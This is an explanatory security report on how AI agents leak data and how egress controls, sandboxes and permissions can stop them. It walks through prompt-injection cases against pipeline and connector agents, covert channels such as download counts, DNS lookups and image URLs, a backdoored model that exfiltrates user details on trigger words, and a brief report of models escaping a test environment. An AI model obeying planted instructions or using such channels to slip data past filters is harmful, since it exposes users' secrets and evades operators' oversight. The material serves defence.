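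Lasso, which sells security products for AI, also concludes that a defence must judge the agent's intent. But the first attack could have been stopped without judging intent, by letting the agent write only to the user's own GitHub projects. Keeping the real keys outside the sandbox would also have left little of value in the file.

### Secrets published by build pipelines

In NemoClaw a user started the task, but agents also work in build pipelines, the automated jobs that a software project runs when somebody changes its code, opens a pull request or files an issue (a bug report or request). These jobs often have access to keys for publishing packages or managing cloud accounts. Companies use agents in them to sort issues and review changes, and on a public project anyone can write the text that the agent reads.

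In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed flaws in pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which he had tested on the companies' own projects with their default settings. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he explains that prompt injection was only the means of delivering the attacks. The flaws were in the harness, the program around the model, which approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default. Neither decision is unreasonable alone, but together they put secrets on a public page.

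Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude in GitHub pipelines, needed three rounds of repairs, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on Meged's August talk. At first the harness approved certain git commands in advance and ran 23 checks on their wording. Meged found an ordinary git option that passed the checks but made git start another program, which exposed every secret in the job. Anthropic then removed most of the agent's access to commands.

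Claude Code also approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read files, but it restricted only a few of them to the project folder. Meged used one of the unrestricted commands to read the job's secrets, and a reporting feature copied the result into the job's published summary. Anthropic first told him that the restriction on reading was never meant as a security barrier, but it closed the reporting route after this demonstration.

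That left a tool for fetching web pages, which could visit about 98 sites without approval. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see how often people download it. Meged showed that an agent could reveal a secret by choosing which pages to fetch, because its fetches could change these public download counts. The counter was a storage channel in Lampson's terms. A rule that allowed only downloads would not have prevented the leak, since the downloads themselves carried the information.

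OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, traces the problem to the approval of Hugging Face's whole domain, including pages an attacker controls. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.163, and the cloud security company Wiz dates the advisory to 13 June.

Meanwhile, Microsoft (2026) had found another flaw in the same product. Anthropic had removed the job's secrets from the sandbox where shell commands ran, but the tool for reading files worked outside that sandbox and could still read the Anthropic API key. Microsoft got Claude to print the key in an altered form that GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials did not recognise. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files six days later in version 2.1.128.

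Google's flaws were given the highest possible severity score, 10.0. When its Gemini CLI agent ran in a pipeline, it automatically trusted settings stored in the project folder, even if a stranger had supplied the folder. In the mode that approves every action, the agent also ignored the operator's list of permitted commands, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed all of them. Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Operators now have to mark a folder as trusted in their pipelines, and Google warned that some existing pipelines would no longer work as before.

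OpenAI's pipeline used two agents in turn. The first read an untrusted issue and had no credentials. The second held a GitHub token and acted on the first agent's answer after it passed a check. But both worked in the same folder, and the first could write to AGENTS.md, which the second loaded as instructions. The check passed because it examined only the answer. OpenAI separated the two jobs, gave each its own copy of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files.

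Meged praises Anthropic's response but argues that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a company to consider each problem closed. He recommends that the harness check again when a later step uses a result. A command that only reads files becomes dangerous if another component publishes its output outside the job, so the first approval is not enough.

### Thefts in the wild

Lasso and Novee attacked their own test setups or reported what they found to the vendors. Criminals have used the same developer tools to steal large numbers of credentials.

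On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that the versions stayed available for just over five hours. Their install script searched each machine for credentials and posted them to new public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian, a company that tracks leaked secrets, counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 systems, in more than 1,400 repositories. Over 1,100 of the credentials still worked. The attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

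Account binding would not have stopped the uploads, because the data went to the victims' own accounts. The repositories were public, so the attackers didn't need accounts of their own to collect the data.

The malware also used AI tools already installed on the victims' machines, including Claude and Gemini, to search for sensitive files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of its kind. The malicious script was already running with the user's access, so the agents did not cause the breach, but they gave the script a ready-made way to search. According to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, the attackers had obtained the token to publish Nx through a flaw in the project's build pipeline. That one exposed token led to thefts from more than a thousand other machines.

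Attacks of this type continued through 2026. In August, the security firm Aikido found a credential-stealing program in more than 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The attackers had taken over GitHub accounts connected to several widely used libraries. In October, researchers at JFrog traced a smaller worm to 25 package names and 42 GitHub repositories, as IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reported. This worm ran during installation and also exploited features in AI coding assistants that run code automatically.

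A campaign in November began with stolen GitHub credentials. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) cites Aikido's count of 4,837 compromised accounts, which the attacker used to probe 61,764 repositories. Malware ran in the pipelines of more than 1,800 of those repositories and took cloud credentials and tokens for AI services, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent these directly to two servers the attacker controlled. An ordinary domain allowlist on the build machines would have blocked those connections.

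These counts include every infected machine or repository, whether a person or an agent installed the package. They show how common malicious packages have become, but not how much agents add to the danger.

### Controls on installing and publishing

Four controls address these routes directly. The table gives a judgement of how each would have affected four of the cases above, all else being equal.

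| Case | Install scripts disabled | Vetted package mirror | Read-only GitHub token | Separate publishing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso's pull request | Stops the script at installation | No effect, because the code came from GitHub | No effect, because Lasso supplied a token | Stops the upload if the agent cannot write to GitHub itself |
| Lasso's npm package | Stops the script at installation | Stops it unless the review misses it | No effect, because data left through Discord | No effect, for the same reason |
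| Nx | Stops the script at installation | Probably stops it if the mirror delays new versions | Stops the uploads to GitHub | Stops the uploads if only that step can write to GitHub |
| Novee's attacks on Claude Code Action | No effect | No effect | Limits what a thief can do with the GitHub token | Stops secrets in published reports, but not the leak through page requests |

An attacker who expected one of these controls might have chosen another route. Pearl points out that an attacker who finds Discord blocked can switch to GitHub, or vice versa.

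Disabling install scripts is the easiest of the four measures and would have interrupted three of the cases. TechTalks describes it as necessary but shallow, because installers for different programming languages offer many other ways to run code. The October worm started during installation through a file that normally controls how a package is compiled. It declared no install script, so a review that looks only for declared scripts would have missed it. Even with install scripts disabled, a malicious package's code runs with the same access if the agent later uses the package.

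A vetted mirror is an internal copy of the registry that contains only packages the organisation has accepted. If agents download from the mirror, the operator can remove the public registry from the allowlist, which also prevents agents from publishing data there. A mirror that waits a day before accepting new versions would have kept out all the malicious Nx releases. Reviewing 350 packages a month by hand for each developer's machine is hardly practical, so much of the protection has to come from delay and automated scanning.

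Signed build records cannot replace that review. npm's Trusted Publishing feature creates such records, but Bloom found that it identified a project's repository only by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. Those versions would have a valid signature that named the stranger's repository. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable to this attack before GitHub, which owns npm, changed the feature.

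Read-only tokens matter most when an attacker uses the victim's own credentials, as in the Nx thefts. In the November campaign, one stolen token could expose every project its owner could write to, including other people's. Pipeline agents often receive more access than they need. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, by default, Claude Code Action could read and change a project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An agent that only labels issues needs no permission to change code. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with the fewest permissions needed, to limit what a stolen key exposes. A read-only token can still expose private code if the agent has another way to send it out.

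The last control is to let the agent prepare a label, comment or code change but have a separate job with the necessary credential publish it. Microsoft recommends a similar separation, using a rule much like Willison's lethal trifecta that counts the ability to change things as well as the ability to communicate outside. Trusted Publishing applies the idea to packages by replacing developers' permanent publishing tokens with one that the release job receives and that expires within minutes.

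The separation works only if the second job accepts nothing from the first except the item it is meant to publish. OpenAI's two agents had separate permissions, but the shared folder let one write the other's instructions. The item can also carry data, and how much depends on its form. A label from a fixed list of ten can reveal about three bits. A strict format limits the customer's bill in Lampson's example in a similar way. A code change can contain an entire credentials file. An automatic scan may miss the file, as Microsoft's altered key shows, so somebody has to read the change before it becomes public.

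## Sending data out through connectors, messages and links

Package managers and git run inside the sandbox, so their traffic passes through its network filter, even if the filter sometimes allows traffic it should block. Connectors usually run outside the sandbox. When an agent reads a mailbox or posts to a chat channel through a connector, a program on the user's computer or somebody else's server makes the connection, so the traffic doesn't pass through the sandbox's filter.

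Claude Cowork's local connectors originally ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, tended to break when the virtual machine changed, and could not work with programs on the host such as databases. The company now treats a local connector like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Remote connectors never ran on the user's computer.

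A filter on the office network may miss data that an agent sends from its provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Invisible instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the victim's network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The attack was a demonstration, not a known campaign against users.

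### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a question someone posted as a GitHub issue. The agent's comment goes through several programs before reaching GitHub, and each offers a different chance to check it.

| Step | Where it happens | What a check could examine |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a call containing the tool's name and the comment | The model provider's servers | Whether the comment fits the user's request |
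| The harness runs the call or asks the user first | The user's computer or the provider's servers | The tool, the recipient and the full text |
| The connector adds the user's credential and contacts GitHub | The user's computer or the connector operator's server | Which tools and repositories the agent may use |
| GitHub publishes the comment | GitHub's servers | What the credential permits, and whether the text contains a recognisable key |
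| The result returns to the model | The same programs in reverse | Whether the result contains instructions |
| The interface displays the agent's answer | The user's browser or chat app | Whether the answer would load anything from another site |

The harness is the best place to stop a leak because it has the complete text before anyone outside receives it and has a record of what the agent read earlier in the session. If the connector is remote, its operator has the data as soon as the harness passes on the call. Anthropic says that tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork go through proxies that apply network and file rules.

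The table's last row is easy to overlook because displaying an answer isn't a tool call, so rules about tools don't cover it.

### From private sources to public pages

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needed only GitHub's official connector. The test user had several private repositories and a public one. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the researchers opened an issue containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. This information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

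The user's permissions covered every step, and the data stayed within the user's own GitHub account, so account binding would not have helped. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant argues that GitHub could not fix this alone, because the connector's code worked correctly. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule enforced by software that Invariant sells. The rule would have stopped Claude from opening the private repositories after reading the public issue, but it would also block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

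GitHub has still made the attack harder. In August 2025, it began scanning the connector's calls to public repositories for keys and passwords (GitHub, 2025). The scan is on by default, though most users can override a block, and it would not have detected a salary. A December update lets operators enable individual tools and removes text that human readers cannot see (GitHub, 2025). It also offers a "lockdown mode", which shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the public repository.

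Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue. But when somebody proposed such a filter soon after Invariant's report, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it crude because it would probably hide useful contributions too. A maintainer who wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports can't use lockdown mode. Its first versions also checked permissions incorrectly, which could let outsiders' text through. Aikido lists version 1.0.3 as the fix.

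The data can also leave through a different service from the one that delivered the instructions. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes a support worker who asks an agent to process new tickets. An outsider has used the company's contact form to submit a ticket with instructions to gather material from Notion and Slack and put it in a GitHub issue. In another scenario, a GitHub issue leads the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to open the user's Gmail and paste the latest email into a public comment. Comet needed no connector because the user was already logged in to both sites.

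Invariant's one-repository rule would not apply to the support worker's agent, because the agent uses only one repository. Notion and GitHub each receive an ordinary request from an employee authorized to make it. Neither service can detect that documents are moving from Notion to GitHub, because only the harness handles both requests. Lanyado and colleagues suggest giving each agent access to a single system, but they concede that this doesn't suit the support worker, whose job requires several.

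### Images and link previews

An agent with no tool for sending messages can still leak data through its answer. If the answer includes an image, the browser normally requests it without asking the user, and that request sends any data in the image's address to the owner of the site that hosts the image.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered in January 2025. Copilot could read an employee's email and files but could not send email. The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal material, and its answer included an image whose address contained the confidential data.

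Microsoft had three relevant defences, and the attack got past them all:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email was worded as a normal request to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise one of the formats for writing them.
- A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

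Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025 without customers needing to act, and reported no attacks on them. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. This claim is hard to reconcile with Simon Willison's list of demonstrations, which begins with ChatGPT in April 2023.

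Just over a year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar attack on Copilot's search page for businesses. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search term, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then found an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. A subject line can be enough for an attacker because services often put login codes there.

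Microsoft's filter neutralised the image only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The browser policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives, so Bing sent the title to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it, according to The Next Web.

The fix for EchoLeak evidently did not cover every approved service that could relay data. As with Cowork's allowlist, approving a domain also allowed every function the domain offered. Varonis recommends checking the whole list for services that fetch URLs on request, and sanitizing each answer before any of it is displayed.

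Messaging apps create the same problem with link previews. When somebody posts a link, the app often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link with private data in the address, this fetch sends the data to the linked site before anyone clicks. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, so the leak can happen in a private chat between the agent and its user.

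Willison (2024) passed on a warning about link previews from Johann Rehberger, who noticed that a program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw with Telegram was still exposed by default. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected platforms. Developers of an agent's chat integration can fix this more easily than its users, most of whom have no reason to think of a preview as an outgoing connection.

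### Tools designed to collect data

In the GitHub and Copilot cases, the tools were legitimate and the attacker supplied only text. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool and wait for people to install it. The agent chooses a tool by reading the names and descriptions of those it has, then decides what information to pass to it.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a tool's name and description alone could make an agent hand over the user's request, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write descriptions, rewarding it when a test agent chose the malicious tool and when the information the agent passed closely matched the original. Training used 800 simulated users, and the main test used 200 others. The resulting descriptions contained no obvious commands and read like technical documentation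 for a tool that needed full information to work properly.

Agents running the model used in training chose the malicious tool in 86–92% of cases, depending on the information the attacker wanted. Agents running six other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, chose it in 56–85%. When they did, they usually copied the user's request almost word for word. The similarity scores cover only cases where the agent chose the tool, so they overstate how much an attacker would obtain on average.

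The researchers also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. That rate is much lower, but Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, while most of the simulated users had no more than six. The attack weakened against the simulated agents as the number of honest tools increased, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from Claude.

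Four detectors that look for malicious text in tool descriptions missed 97–100% of the attacks. One, Ant Group's MCPScan, was designed for connectors and can also inspect a tool's code. Jia and colleagues could not test that feature because their tools contained only harmless placeholder code. A real malicious tool on the user's computer would need code to send the data on, and a scanner might find that code. A remote tool needs nothing suspicious on the user's computer, because calling the tool delivers the data to whoever operates it.

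The team also tested three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Chose the malicious tool | Chose the correct tool when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 34–67% | 18% |
| StruQ | 6–9% | 15% |
| SecAlign | 6–10% | 17% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 33–68% | 17% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the success of StruQ and SecAlign mainly to a loss of general ability with tools. These models did pass lower-quality information to tools, but they still chose the correct tool 15% or 17% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model. That drop is too small to explain why they chose the malicious tool so much less often. The defences may be better than the paper suggests, although a model that so rarely picks the right tool is a poor one to test them on.

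ContextLeak assumes the user has already installed the malicious tool and does not measure how often that happens. It also does not cover files or emails that the agent retrieves with other tools, because the malicious tool was usually the first and only one the agent called.

### Approving a tool and approving a request

A malicious model can also leak data through harmless tools. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal. The researchers trained open models to behave normally until a question contained certain words common in a particular field, such as live streaming or dementia care. The model then read the user's stored personal details and sent them to a server the attacker controlled, encoded in the address of what looked like a search request. A victim would have downloaded the model thinking it was a specialist assistant.

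The researchers tested models from Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The models showed the hidden behaviour on 94–99% of questions containing the chosen words. When at least two such words were needed to trigger it, they showed it on no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions. Their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested only the quality of the answers would probably not notice the behaviour.

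The attacker's server could also return text that led the model to ask the user for more details. Between 81% and 87% of these replies got past a relevance ranking and one of two filters, NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard. The filters checked only what came back from the search, not the outgoing request, which already contained the stolen data. The experiments used synthetic users and did not test a network filter. The paper's figures for longer conversations are calculations that assume the user keeps answering questions.

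Back-Reveal exploits the way agents ask for permission. A user who approves a web search tool usually approves every search the agent will make with it, instead of seeing each full address before the agent opens it. Zhang and Pei point out that many interfaces shorten long addresses and that even detailed logs often leave out the full request. A user who wanted to check might have no way to see personal details being sent out.

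Approving each request individually works best when the person approving it can read the outgoing content. In the GitHub case, anyone reading the pull request could have recognised a salary. Back-Reveal's encoded data, however, would look to most people like the strings of letters and numbers found in many harmless web addresses. When the content is unreadable, software has to check or refuse the request.

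### What an audit of a connector covers

Auditing GitHub's connector would not have prevented Invariant's attack, because the attacker's text arrived later, in an issue that anyone could write. Anthropic therefore recommends checking results from network-connected tools, even trusted ones, as strictly as web pages. A small, fast model can check each result before the main model reads it. The check adds delay and will miss some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs after a theft.

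An audit of a local tool stays valid as long as the operator keeps the same version, but the owner of a remote tool can change it after approval. The owner of a remote connector could pass review with an honest description and later replace it with one like those in ContextLeak. The harness could save the approved description and require new approval if it changes, but this would not detect server changes that leave the description the same. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory and advises people to treat others as untrusted and try them with fake data first.

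### Limiting what leaves

Read-only access would have prevented the pull request in Invariant's demonstration. An operator can limit GitHub's connector to tools for reading, such as those for files and issues. The restriction has to cover every connector the agent uses, because an agent may be able to read from one service and write to another, as the support worker's agent could. It must also cover web requests, because EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through an image's address even though Copilot had no tool for sending email.

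Limiting an agent to fixed recipients works well when it sends internal reports or notifications. An agent that can post only to one staff channel cannot publish a document on GitHub. The limit is much less effective for a support agent, because it has to reply to whoever wrote the ticket, and that person may be the attacker. Fixing the recipient also doesn't prevent a link preview from contacting another site.

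Blocking remote images and previews has little downside, since few answers need them. It would have stopped EchoLeak and SearchLeak from sending data automatically. The block has to apply everywhere the agent's output appears, including chat apps and answers the agent is still writing. A user can still send data by clicking a link, so the interface should remove links to unapproved sites or at least show the full address.

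When the agent opens links itself, as in ShadowLeak, the harness can check each address first. Zhang and Pei propose a list of approved sites, limits on how much data an address can contain and a search for long encoded strings, but they did not test these measures. They also say that approved lists are impractical for agents that search widely, and that searching for encoded strings would raise many false alarms because normal addresses contain so many of them. An approved list seems workable for a medical assistant that needs twenty reference sites, but not for a general research agent.

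A stricter check would let the agent open only complete, unaltered addresses that the user or an independent search engine supplied, so the model could not insert a password into an address. The model could still leak a little information by choosing which of several pages to visit, as in Novee's attack through Hugging Face's download counts.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps most when the action publishes or sends something readable. Lanyado and colleagues recommend showing the user which system the data comes from and which it is going to. The prompt should also include the full outgoing text, because "Create pull request?" would not have shown Invariant's test user that the request included their salary. People would soon approve without reading if the harness asked about every tool call, so it should ask only when content is about to reach someone outside the organisation.

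## How an egress filter decides what may leave

Installing one large library can cause hundreds of network requests, too many for a person to confirm one by one. An egress filter, usually a proxy, automatically allows or blocks each one. It can check much more than the request's destination, although Cowork's original proxy checked only that.

Suppose a coding agent uses its package manager to download a library from registry.npmjs.org. A thorough filter checks that request several times on its way out, with more information each time.

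### One request, step by step

An egress filter can only check requests that reach it. Most programs use a proxy if their settings name one, but a malicious install script can ignore the settings and connect directly. The operating system therefore has to refuse every connection that does not go to the proxy. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment where a firewall rule does this for every program the agent starts, and the agent lacks the privileges to change the rule. A check inside the agent's own software would be weaker. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, such a check can inspect a command before it starts but has no control over the programs that the command launches.

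At this stage the operating system has only a numerical address and a port, which is enough to refuse direct connections but not to tell whether they are legitimate. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to port 443.

The package manager next gives the proxy a name, registry.npmjs.org, and the proxy compares it with the allowlist. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a filter that also matches the port, so approving a website does not approve an administration service on another port of the same host. The proxy can now refuse any unlisted destination, but it cannot distinguish one customer's account from another's without account binding.

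When nobody has written a list of approved hosts, the filter's default determines what may leave. Sandboxes from the hosting company Vercel have unrestricted internet access by default. Cloudflare (2026) blocks unlisted hosts only after an operator sets a list, and its example list approves all of github.com and npmjs.org. Claude Code once had a flaw, CVE-2025-66479, in which an empty list left the network open instead of closing it. To guard against such gaps, Davidovich and colleagues test every restriction before the agent starts and cancel the run if one is inactive.

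The proxy should look up a name's numerical address only after finding the name on the list, because the lookup sends the name to outside servers. The proxy also has to check the address it gets back, since the owner of a domain can point it at any address, including one inside the operator's own network. The proxy that Davidovich and colleagues built refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata service, which can provide credentials to programs running on a cloud machine. Commey's filter does not check the address, which he lists as a limitation.

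When a program opens an encrypted connection, it announces the server's name in readable form. Encryption hides most of what it sends after that, and many filters check only that name. Vercel warns that a program can announce an approved name and put a different one in the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. Many providers reject requests where the two names differ, but Vercel's firewall does not by default. The traffic can reach only servers that answer for the approved name, but those servers may also host another customer's site.

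The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to compare the two names. It presents its own certificate, which the operator has set the sandbox to trust, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Joos and Pradel's system decrypts all web traffic, while Vercel's firewall decrypts it only for domains whose rules require it. Decryption breaks programs that accept only particular certificates, such as OpenAI's desktop and mobile apps. It also exposes every password that passes through the proxy to an attacker who takes it over.

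Once the request is decrypted, the proxy can check its method and path. Downloading a package uses GET, while publishing one uses PUT. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes OpenShell rules that permit GET requests to a service but block POST and PUT. These are in addition to the program-specific rules that Lasso tested. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes further rules on headers and the query, the part of a web address that carries search terms and similar data. But data can still leave in the address of a GET request or through the choice of which package to download.

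The body is the content that a request submits. A package download doesn't need a body, so the proxy can refuse any download that has one. When a request does need a body, the proxy can search it for secrets. Commey's filter searches the body, the address and all the headers for private keys and common token formats. When he limited the search to the body, two more of his test attacks succeeded.

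Finally, the registry may respond with a redirect to another address. If the package manager follows it, the new request goes through the proxy, which runs every check again. The risk is greater when the filter makes requests for the agent, as Commey's does. Commey's filter therefore follows a redirect only to an address the agent could have contacted without approval, and it repeats this check at each further redirect. No filter on the operator's side can check a request that an approved server makes by itself, such as Bing's image fetch in the SearchLeak attack.

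### A policy for a coding agent

Suppose a company's agent works on one private GitHub repository, installs npm packages and calls a model. The table gives a policy for this agent that uses all these checks.

| Destination | Allowed | Refused | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Package downloads | Publishing, logging in, and any request with a body | Short pieces of data in the names of requested packages |
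| Code host | Downloading named repositories; pushing changes to the company's repository | Other repositories, gists, issues and comments | Anything in the code the agent pushes |
| Model provider | Requests for model output, with the session's own credential | File storage, other accounts' keys, and options that make the provider fetch web pages | Everything in the prompt, which the provider receives by design |
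| Anything else | Nothing | Direct connections, private addresses and the agent's own name lookups | Whatever a supporting service will carry |

Rules for the code host need the most care. Git uses POST for downloads as well as uploads, so a rule that permits only GET would stop the agent from copying a repository. The URL path differs for the two operations and includes the names of the repository and its owner, so the proxy can allow pushes to a single repository. Git puts the branch name in the request body, so to limit pushes to one branch, an operator needs a proxy that can parse git's protocol, like the one Anthropic built for Claude Code on the web.

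The registry rule would also block npm's automatic security audit, which submits a list of installed packages. The operator can turn the audit off or write an exception for it. The operator can also delete the model provider's row unless the harness, the program that calls the model, runs inside the sandbox.

Under this policy, if an install script tried to send keys to an unknown server, the filter would block the request because the server's name isn't approved. It would also block Lasso's pull request to its own project, even with Lasso's valid token, because the path isn't approved. But if the agent committed a file of passwords to the company's repository, the filter would let it through, and everyone with access to the repository could read the passwords.

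The policy can also change during a task. Vercel suggests starting with full internet access to install packages, then locking the sandbox down before it runs untrusted code. But install scripts are untrusted code too, and the malicious Nx releases stole credentials during installation. It would be safer to apply the registry rule from the start, copy in private files only after installation, and then remove the registry from the list.

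### Name lookups

Most programs must look up a website's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS) before connecting to it. The program sends the website's name to a resolver, a server that finds the address by querying other servers. If the resolver has no stored answer, the query eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that a program has written into the name it looks up, even if the sandbox never connects to the attacker's server. A filter that checks only web requests misses this traffic.

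Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported in March 2026 that the "Sandbox" mode of AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service in which agents run Python code, restricted outbound connections but still allowed name lookups. Researchers at Phantom Labs, part of the security company BeyondTrust, put instructions in a data file. An agent that analysed the file could then write code that exchanged messages with an outside server through lookups alone. They ran commands, listed storage buckets and extracted whole files, including credentials, while the environment showed network access as off.

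How much an attacker could take depended on the interpreter's permissions. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit can include full access to the account's stored secrets and read access to every storage bucket.

AWS called the behaviour intended and changed its documentation to say that Sandbox mode allows lookups, but the timeline from BeyondTrust (2026) shows that the company was less certain. By November 2025 AWS had released a fix, withdrawn it and begun work on a better one. In December it decided to change the documentation instead. It closed the route on 15 April 2026, a month after the disclosure.

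AWS's restrictions left out a service the sandbox relied on, and AWS stopped the leak in April by changing the perimeter. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, concluded from the case that "perimeter controls are architecturally insufficient" for agents that execute code, but the April repair counts against a claim that broad.

Another expert quoted by Infosecurity Magazine advised customers to move sensitive work to VPC mode, where the code runs in the customer's own private network. Gębala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested this on 26 April and found that VPC mode still let DNS lookups out unless the customer added AWS's DNS firewall. AWS's automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails both Public and Sandbox modes but tests only the mode, so a customer using VPC mode without the firewall could pass it and still have the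 leak.

In a test reported in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), a secret left a container whose firewall dropped every packet except DNS lookups. A resolver that answered only for approved names stopped the leak, and its log of refused lookups revealed the attempt. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, but a trusted resolver also needs its own allowlist, because if it forwards every query, it will forward the stolen data too. Vercel applies its domain policy to lookups as well as connections, and its strictest mode blocks all lookups.

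### Certificates and other supporting services

Vercel's handling of lookups did not protect it from a different leak, which the security startup AIR disclosed in October 2026. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the attack in general terms. Servers use digital certificates to confirm who is at the other end of a connection. AIR made a certificate that, when the sandbox sent it to an approved server, could cause that server to contact an attacker's server. This second request carried the information out, so the sandbox never communicated with the attacker directly.

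AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel told his team it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its position comes only from the people who found the flaw. The flaw appeared to be long-standing. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited it but could not rule that out.

The approved server passed the data on, as Bing did in SearchLeak. Somebody reviewing the allowlist could have found the Bing route, because image search is an advertised feature, but hardly anyone would think to ask how an approved server checks certificates.

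In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and reached the internet through an approved package proxy. A proxy that downloads packages on request needs its own internet access, but a vetted mirror that serves only stored copies can work offline while the agent is running.

An agent can also act through other programs on the same machine. Commey reproduces a published attack in which agents in Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach a privileged background program through a local connection. Network filters often ignore local connections because they don't leave the machine. Joos and Pradel allow local connections for this reason, but this is safe only if no local program will pass the data on. Before relying on a filter, an operator should find out which supporting services can contact the internet and whether the agent can influence what they send.

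### What an allowlist costs in completed tasks

Stricter filtering can stop an agent from doing its job, and Davidovich and colleagues measured how often. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each combination attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy had no restrictions. The middle one removed the agent's administrator rights. The strictest added read-only system folders, further limits on privileges and an allowlist of 205 domains.

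Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most.

The allowlist seems to explain little of the lost success. The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success was 72.5% without restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest policy, which added the allowlist, read-only folders and extra privilege limits. Those additions together account for only 1.8 of the 7.4 percentage points lost. The allowlist alone made one of the seven tasks impossible, because that task needed a particular file from Hugging Face.

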